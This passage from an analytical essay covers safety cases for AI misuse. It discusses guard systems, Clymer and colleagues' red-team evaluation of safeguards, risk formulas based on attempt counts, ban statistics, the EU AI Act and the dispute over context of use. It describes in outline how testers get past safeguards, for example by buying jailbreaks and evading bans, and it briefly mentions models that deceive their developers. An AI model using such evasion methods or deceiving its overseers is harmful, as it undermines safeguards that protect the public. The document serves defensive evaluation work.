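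Restricting both the job and the users works better. A company could give its staff an agent that scans only the servers on a list kept by its network team. Staff could ask the server question without giving a reason, because the agent can't reach anyone else's machines and only staff can use it. The remaining risk is that an employee wants to attack the company, which is already a risk with everyone who has a password.

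### A small domain for each guard

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can yet guarantee the behaviour of the AI parts of a system to the standard that critical uses require. They prefer to surround those parts with guards, which are simpler systems that check or override them. The most trustworthy guards use conventional engineering and no AI, but they tend to be crude. For example, a guard that brakes a car whenever radar detects an obstacle will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

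Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each for a small set of conditions called a micro-ODD. In traffic, a guard could combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a highway, a different guard could use cameras to look further ahead and slow the car earlier. A detector recognises which conditions apply and selects the matching guard. Engineers then have to show only that each guard works in its own conditions and that the detector is reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task may be simple enough to do without AI.

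The closest equivalent for a language model is probably an agent that acts through a few fixed tools. Each tool could have its own guard:

- A refund guard allows payments of up to £50 for an order that exists and hasn't already had a refund.
- A database guard allows the agent to read certain tables but not to change them.
- A network guard allows connections only to servers on an approved list.

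An ordinary program can enforce these rules because each request to a tool has fixed fields, such as an amount or an address. It can select the guard from the tool's name alone, and no guard requires information about the user's intent. A dishonest customer may still get £50, but the company chose that limit knowing that some customers lie.

Engineers do have to consider the guards together. If the database guard lets the agent read customers' addresses and an email guard lets it write to outsiders, an intruder could use both permissions to steal the addresses. A thousand refunds of £50 could also cost more than the company intended. Engineers can add rules about combinations and totals, but the number of rules grows quickly as they add tools.

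Micro-ODDs are therefore realistic for customer-service agents with a few tools, office agents that follow a set procedure, and machinery with known physical limits. They also suit models whose output a reliable program can check, such as a schedule or a design that a simulator can test. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in those cases it doesn't matter how the model arrived at its proposal.

They are much less realistic for a general chatbot. A paragraph about toxins has no field that states how dangerous it is, so the guard would have to interpret language, making it another safeguard classifier with the same uncertain error rate. A coding agent falls in between, because a guard can stop it from connecting to a stranger's server but can't control what happens after the user copies the agent's code to another computer.

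The table compares these boundaries with refusal training.

| Boundary | What the company inspects | Who bears the burden | Where intent returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The prompt's wording and tone | Honest people whose questions sound alarming | Openly, as a guess from the text |
| Content of the answer | The answer, judged against a written policy | Legitimate users who need the withheld detail | In the choice of worst plausible recipient, and in exceptions for stated malice and flagged accounts |
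| Added capability | The answer, compared with what other models and tools provide | Professionals who need abilities that only the newest models have | In assumptions about who would misuse the answer and what they can already do |
| Narrow deployment | The job, the available tools and the list of users | People who are not on the list or have an unusual task | In trust that the listed users mean no harm |
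| Guards with micro-ODDs | The fields of each proposed action | Users with legitimate exceptions, and engineers who have to specify every rule | In the amount of dishonest use that the limits tolerate |

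## Intent as an assumption in a safety case

A safety case can treat harmful intent as an assumption about everyone who can reach the system: how many people attempt harm, how able they are, and how long they keep trying. Similarly, a company that caps refunds at £50 needs a rough idea of how many customers will lie, because the policy costs little if one in a thousand lies and a great deal if half do. The argument doesn't depend on telling an administrator from an intruder, so it can still apply when the two send identical messages.

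### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote such a case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold. The paper leaves the type of harm open, though parts of its evidence concern novices who want to make pathogens. The argument has three main claims:

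1. The assistant could push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. As long as the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards working for as long as the assistant is available.

A "novice" is a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the route in question. The case therefore leaves out trained specialists and people who give up within two weeks. Leaving out specialists is safe only if the assistant can't help them much. Experts have to judge this from tests of what the model can do, and their judgement gets harder to defend as models improve.

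Most of the evidence supports the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. The developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past its safeguards and obtain answers to these requests. The developer records how long each tester takes and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).

Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

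The testers have to be at least as good at evading safeguards as real novices. The developer hires people with a record of doing so, pays them well for success, and lets them buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice with some money could. They can start with the easiest requests, while a real novice would need the answers in a particular order. None of them should own shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer a quick release to a thorough test. If all this works, the results overstate how easily novices evade the safeguards, and the developer has accounted for the attackers' ability without examining its customers.

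### From testing time to risk

To turn the testers' times into an estimate of risk, Clymer and colleagues use this formula:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates *R* twice, once without the assistant and once with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

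In this model, safeguards work by making novices take longer:

*p*<sub>with safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

A novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests, plus *E*(*r*) days to evade safeguards. Suppose a project needs 200 answers and a novice asks for five a day. Without safeguards, the novice has all the answers after 40 days. If evasion adds 80 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 120. Perhaps 40% of novices would persist for 40 days but only 1% for 120. The safeguards would then stop most of the people willing to persist for 40 days, because they would give up before day 120, even if every classifier were very bad at judging intent.

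This part of the argument suits slow projects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, or when the harm comes too quickly for the developer to respond. Both problems apply to the server question, and an intruder who finishes the same day would not count as making an attempt under the paper's definition.

### Two hundred attempts a year

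A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the number of people who try. Suppose that novices make 200 serious attempts a year, 1% of them get past the safeguards, and 10% of those gain decisive help, without which they would have failed:

200 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.2 events a year

That is one event every five years on average. Without the safeguards, if 40% of the novices got their answers, the same calculation would give 8 events a year. These figures are invented, but they show what a developer would have to defend. The next table changes only the number of attempts. Its third column assumes that events happen independently.

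| Serious attempts a year | Expected events a year | Chance of at least one event in a year | Share of attempts that can pass if the limit is 0.2 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 2% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 86% | 0.1% |

If the estimated number of attempts is off by a factor of ten, so is the estimated risk. A developer that assumed 200 attempts when the actual number was 2,000 would need safeguards ten times as effective to keep risk at the level it promised. More red-teaming can improve the estimate of what share of attempts succeed, but not the estimate of how many people are trying.

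A developer needs to know roughly how many malicious attempts to expect before it can claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can choose between safeguards while knowing almost nothing about how common malice is, because a new classifier that halves the share of attempts that pass also halves the expected number of harmful events, whether there are 20 attempts or 2,000.

Expected values can also hide bad years. A 1% pass rate could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance, or that the safeguards stop everyone for 99 years and nobody in the hundredth, after someone publishes a jailbreak that works on any request. In the second case, all 200 attempts in the bad year would get past the safeguards and 20 would succeed. The average is 0.2 events a year in both cases, but a government would probably care about the difference between them.

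Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden release of such a jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to finish their projects. A developer that promises to repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attempts, which seems optimistic, because people who had given up might well try again once they heard about it.

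The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions. A developer can compensate by choosing a pessimistic value for each parameter. But overly pessimistic values would produce warnings about assistants that are safe enough, and companies would learn to ignore the warnings.

### Where the number could come from

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate quantities of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine types of cyberattack, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change these factors for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

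The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no such limit. The researchers also asked language models to play the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. The researchers advise against using the paper's exact figures for decisions.

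It also treats the number of attackers as something that AI can change. A model that makes phishing easier may help existing criminals succeed more often and bring in people who would not otherwise have tried. A developer that based its estimate of 200 attempts on the years before its model existed would miss these newcomers. An effective safeguard could reduce the number by leading attackers to use another company's model instead. The number therefore depends partly on the developer's own decisions.

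Criminal investigations can provide evidence of intent, since police and courts look into what people meant to do, but few reach the company whose model someone used. Anthropic reports that in the second half of 2025 governments sent it two demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and 20 demands for other data, covering 55 accounts. Some of these demands may have been unrelated to misuse of the model. The figures also probably leave out people whose attempts at misuse failed without being noticed.

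Banned accounts are much more numerous and much harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025 update), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026 update).

An almost eightfold rise in six months is unlikely to mean that eight times as many people wanted to cause harm. Anthropic may have gained users, improved its detection, or enforced different rules. The later figures include accounts that broke the terms of service or came from unsupported regions, whereas the description for early 2025 mentions only the usage policy. One person can also open many accounts. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, so some banned users had done nothing wrong. The count also leaves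 out malicious users the company failed to notice.

Threat reports come closer to serious attempts because analysts have studied each case. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, fewer than one for every 2,000 accounts it banned for any reason in 2025. Anthropic included only accounts it knew enough about to classify the techniques they used. Careful attackers who left few traces are probably under-represented, so any total scaled up from the 832 would be a guess.

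Other reports show how much detection depends on luck and on other companies. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may also use several companies' models at different stages of their work. Each company then has only part of the evidence, and adding up the companies' totals would count some attackers more than once.

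Even a well-documented case can be hard to count. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China's Hunan province, who ran groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations. This could count as one operation, two attackers or fifty attacks. The choice of unit doesn't matter much if the developer uses it throughout, but multiplying a pass rate per attacker by a number of attacks would give a meaningless result.

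Trends are also hard to establish. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that growth in incident records is not the same as growth in actual incidents. Goldstein and Sastry write in *The PPOu Framework* that it is often unclear whether concerns about malicious use misestimate its likelihood and severity, which could mean overestimating them as well as underestimating them.

A company could roughly estimate how many attempts it misses by comparing two detection methods, much as ecologists compare two catches to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one method finds 100 serious attempts, another finds 80, and 20 appear on both lists. The second method found a fifth of the attempts on the first list, so if it finds the same share of all attempts, the total is about 400. This assumes that the two methods miss attempts independently. If the most careful attackers escape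 both, as seems likely, the true number is higher. The estimate would still be more useful than a count of bans, which leaves out everyone the company hasn't caught.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

European law also requires product makers to plan for misuse, but not to identify who will commit it. The EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This definition refers to the provider's intent, not the requester's, as does Khlaaf's proposal for operating domains.

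"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example, a recruiter using software that ranks job applicants might reject everyone below the top ten without reading their applications, or might deliberately use the software to screen out older candidates. The definition doesn't mention motive, so it seems to cover both the lazy recruiter and the malicious one.

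The safety case requires more than showing that misuse is foreseeable. Someone will undoubtedly use a public chatbot to look for ways into other people's servers, which makes this misuse foreseeable, but knowing that doesn't help a developer decide whether to assume 200 attempts or 2,000.

General-purpose models fit these definitions badly, because a model that can do many different tasks has no particular intended purpose to depart from. The Act defines these models by the wide range of tasks they can perform and gives them separate rules. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category based mainly on capabilities, have extra duties, including adversarial testing and reducing the systemic risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

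Context becomes relevant again when somebody chooses a use for the model. If a company gives a general-purpose system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, it takes on the duties of a provider. The Act therefore assesses models mainly by their capabilities and high-risk systems mainly by their intended purpose. Researchers disagree about whether an assessment of capabilities can support a safety case by itself.

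### The dispute over context

Some safety engineers, many of them at the University of York, insist on a defined context of use. McDermid and colleagues point out that jailbreak success rates of tens of percent are far above the usual targets for dangerous failures, which can be one in a million operations or fewer. But they add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context. For example, a jailbroken recipe assistant that swears at its user poses little hazard.

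Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, find that safety cases for frontier AI mostly lack a defined context of use. They call the work on these safety cases "significant and essential" but incomplete. A model that could never help anyone make a weapon might still give a hospital the wrong dose, and a safety case that covered only weapons would not reveal that risk.

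Frontier-AI authors justify using safety cases by citing their success in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that this justification fails if those authors leave out the methods that made safety cases work there. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

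Clymer and colleagues avoid some of this criticism, since the developer in their argument keeps testing after release and has a deadline for responding. But their argument starts with a finished model. An argument that started earlier might cover whether to train the model on material about pathogens at all. Clymer and colleagues mention leaving such material out but doubt that this would be fully effective, because dangerous knowledge is often dual-use.

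The best argument in the frontier-AI papers is that a stated context binds only the people who respect it. A provider can write "for recipes only" in its instructions, but someone who wants to break into a server will still ask the model for help. If the developer can show that the model is unable to give dangerous help, that result holds in every context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. When a model has the dangerous ability, the developer needs a control safety case, which also relies on safeguards.

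The argument from inability is strong while it holds, but the engineers can reply that it fails once the model becomes capable enough. The developer then has to show that the safeguards are good enough, which depends on who is attacking them. The formula that Clymer and colleagues use already includes that information, in the number of attempts and the time novices will spend. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents the same work, says that safety cases concern specific systems "in given deployment contexts". The two sides are closer in principle than the dispute suggests. For misuse, the most important part of the deployment context is who can reach the system, and developers can't learn that from a capability test.

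Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the separate traditions of safety and security. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) adopts the classical usage, in which safety is about harm that a system does to its environment and security is about harm that the environment does to the system. The server question spans both, because an intruder in the environment uses the system to harm somebody else there. Feakins and colleagues find the idea of a "national security safety case" surprising, noting that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases apart.

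Security engineers have a precedent for assuming a population of attackers. Nuclear sites plan their protection around a "design basis threat", a description of the adversaries that the site must be able to resist, including their skills and equipment. The definition of a novice with less than $30,000 serves a similar purpose. But a chatbot developer that expects 1% of attempts to succeed also has to account for how often attempts occur, which a nuclear site can leave out of its design by requiring its guards to stop every attack that fits the description.

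Feakins and colleagues' own example shows how hard it is to insist on a narrow context for a general model. They sketch a safety case whose top-level goal, that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", names no application. Under that goal, they consider two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and list controls from training to monitoring after release. This argument is fuller than one based only on tests of the finished model, but it still relies heavily on capabilities and safeguards. In an earlier paper, *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) acknowledge that general-purpose AI can exceed the bounds of assurance methods designed for a specific context.

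Habli and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. The argument about a general-purpose model becomes one module in a safety case for the whole system, alongside modules on the system's engineering and the ethics of using it. For misuse, this suggests a sensible division of work in which the model's developer measures how often attackers get past its safeguards, and the company deploying it estimates how many attackers it will face.

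Suppose a firm gives an agent to 500 employees and expects one in 10,000 to attempt serious harm in a year. That is 0.05 attempts a year, compared with 200 for the public assistant. Using the same 1% and 10% figures, the firm would expect one event in 20,000 years. But an employee who already knows the firm's servers is not a novice, so the developer's 1% may be far too low for the firm.
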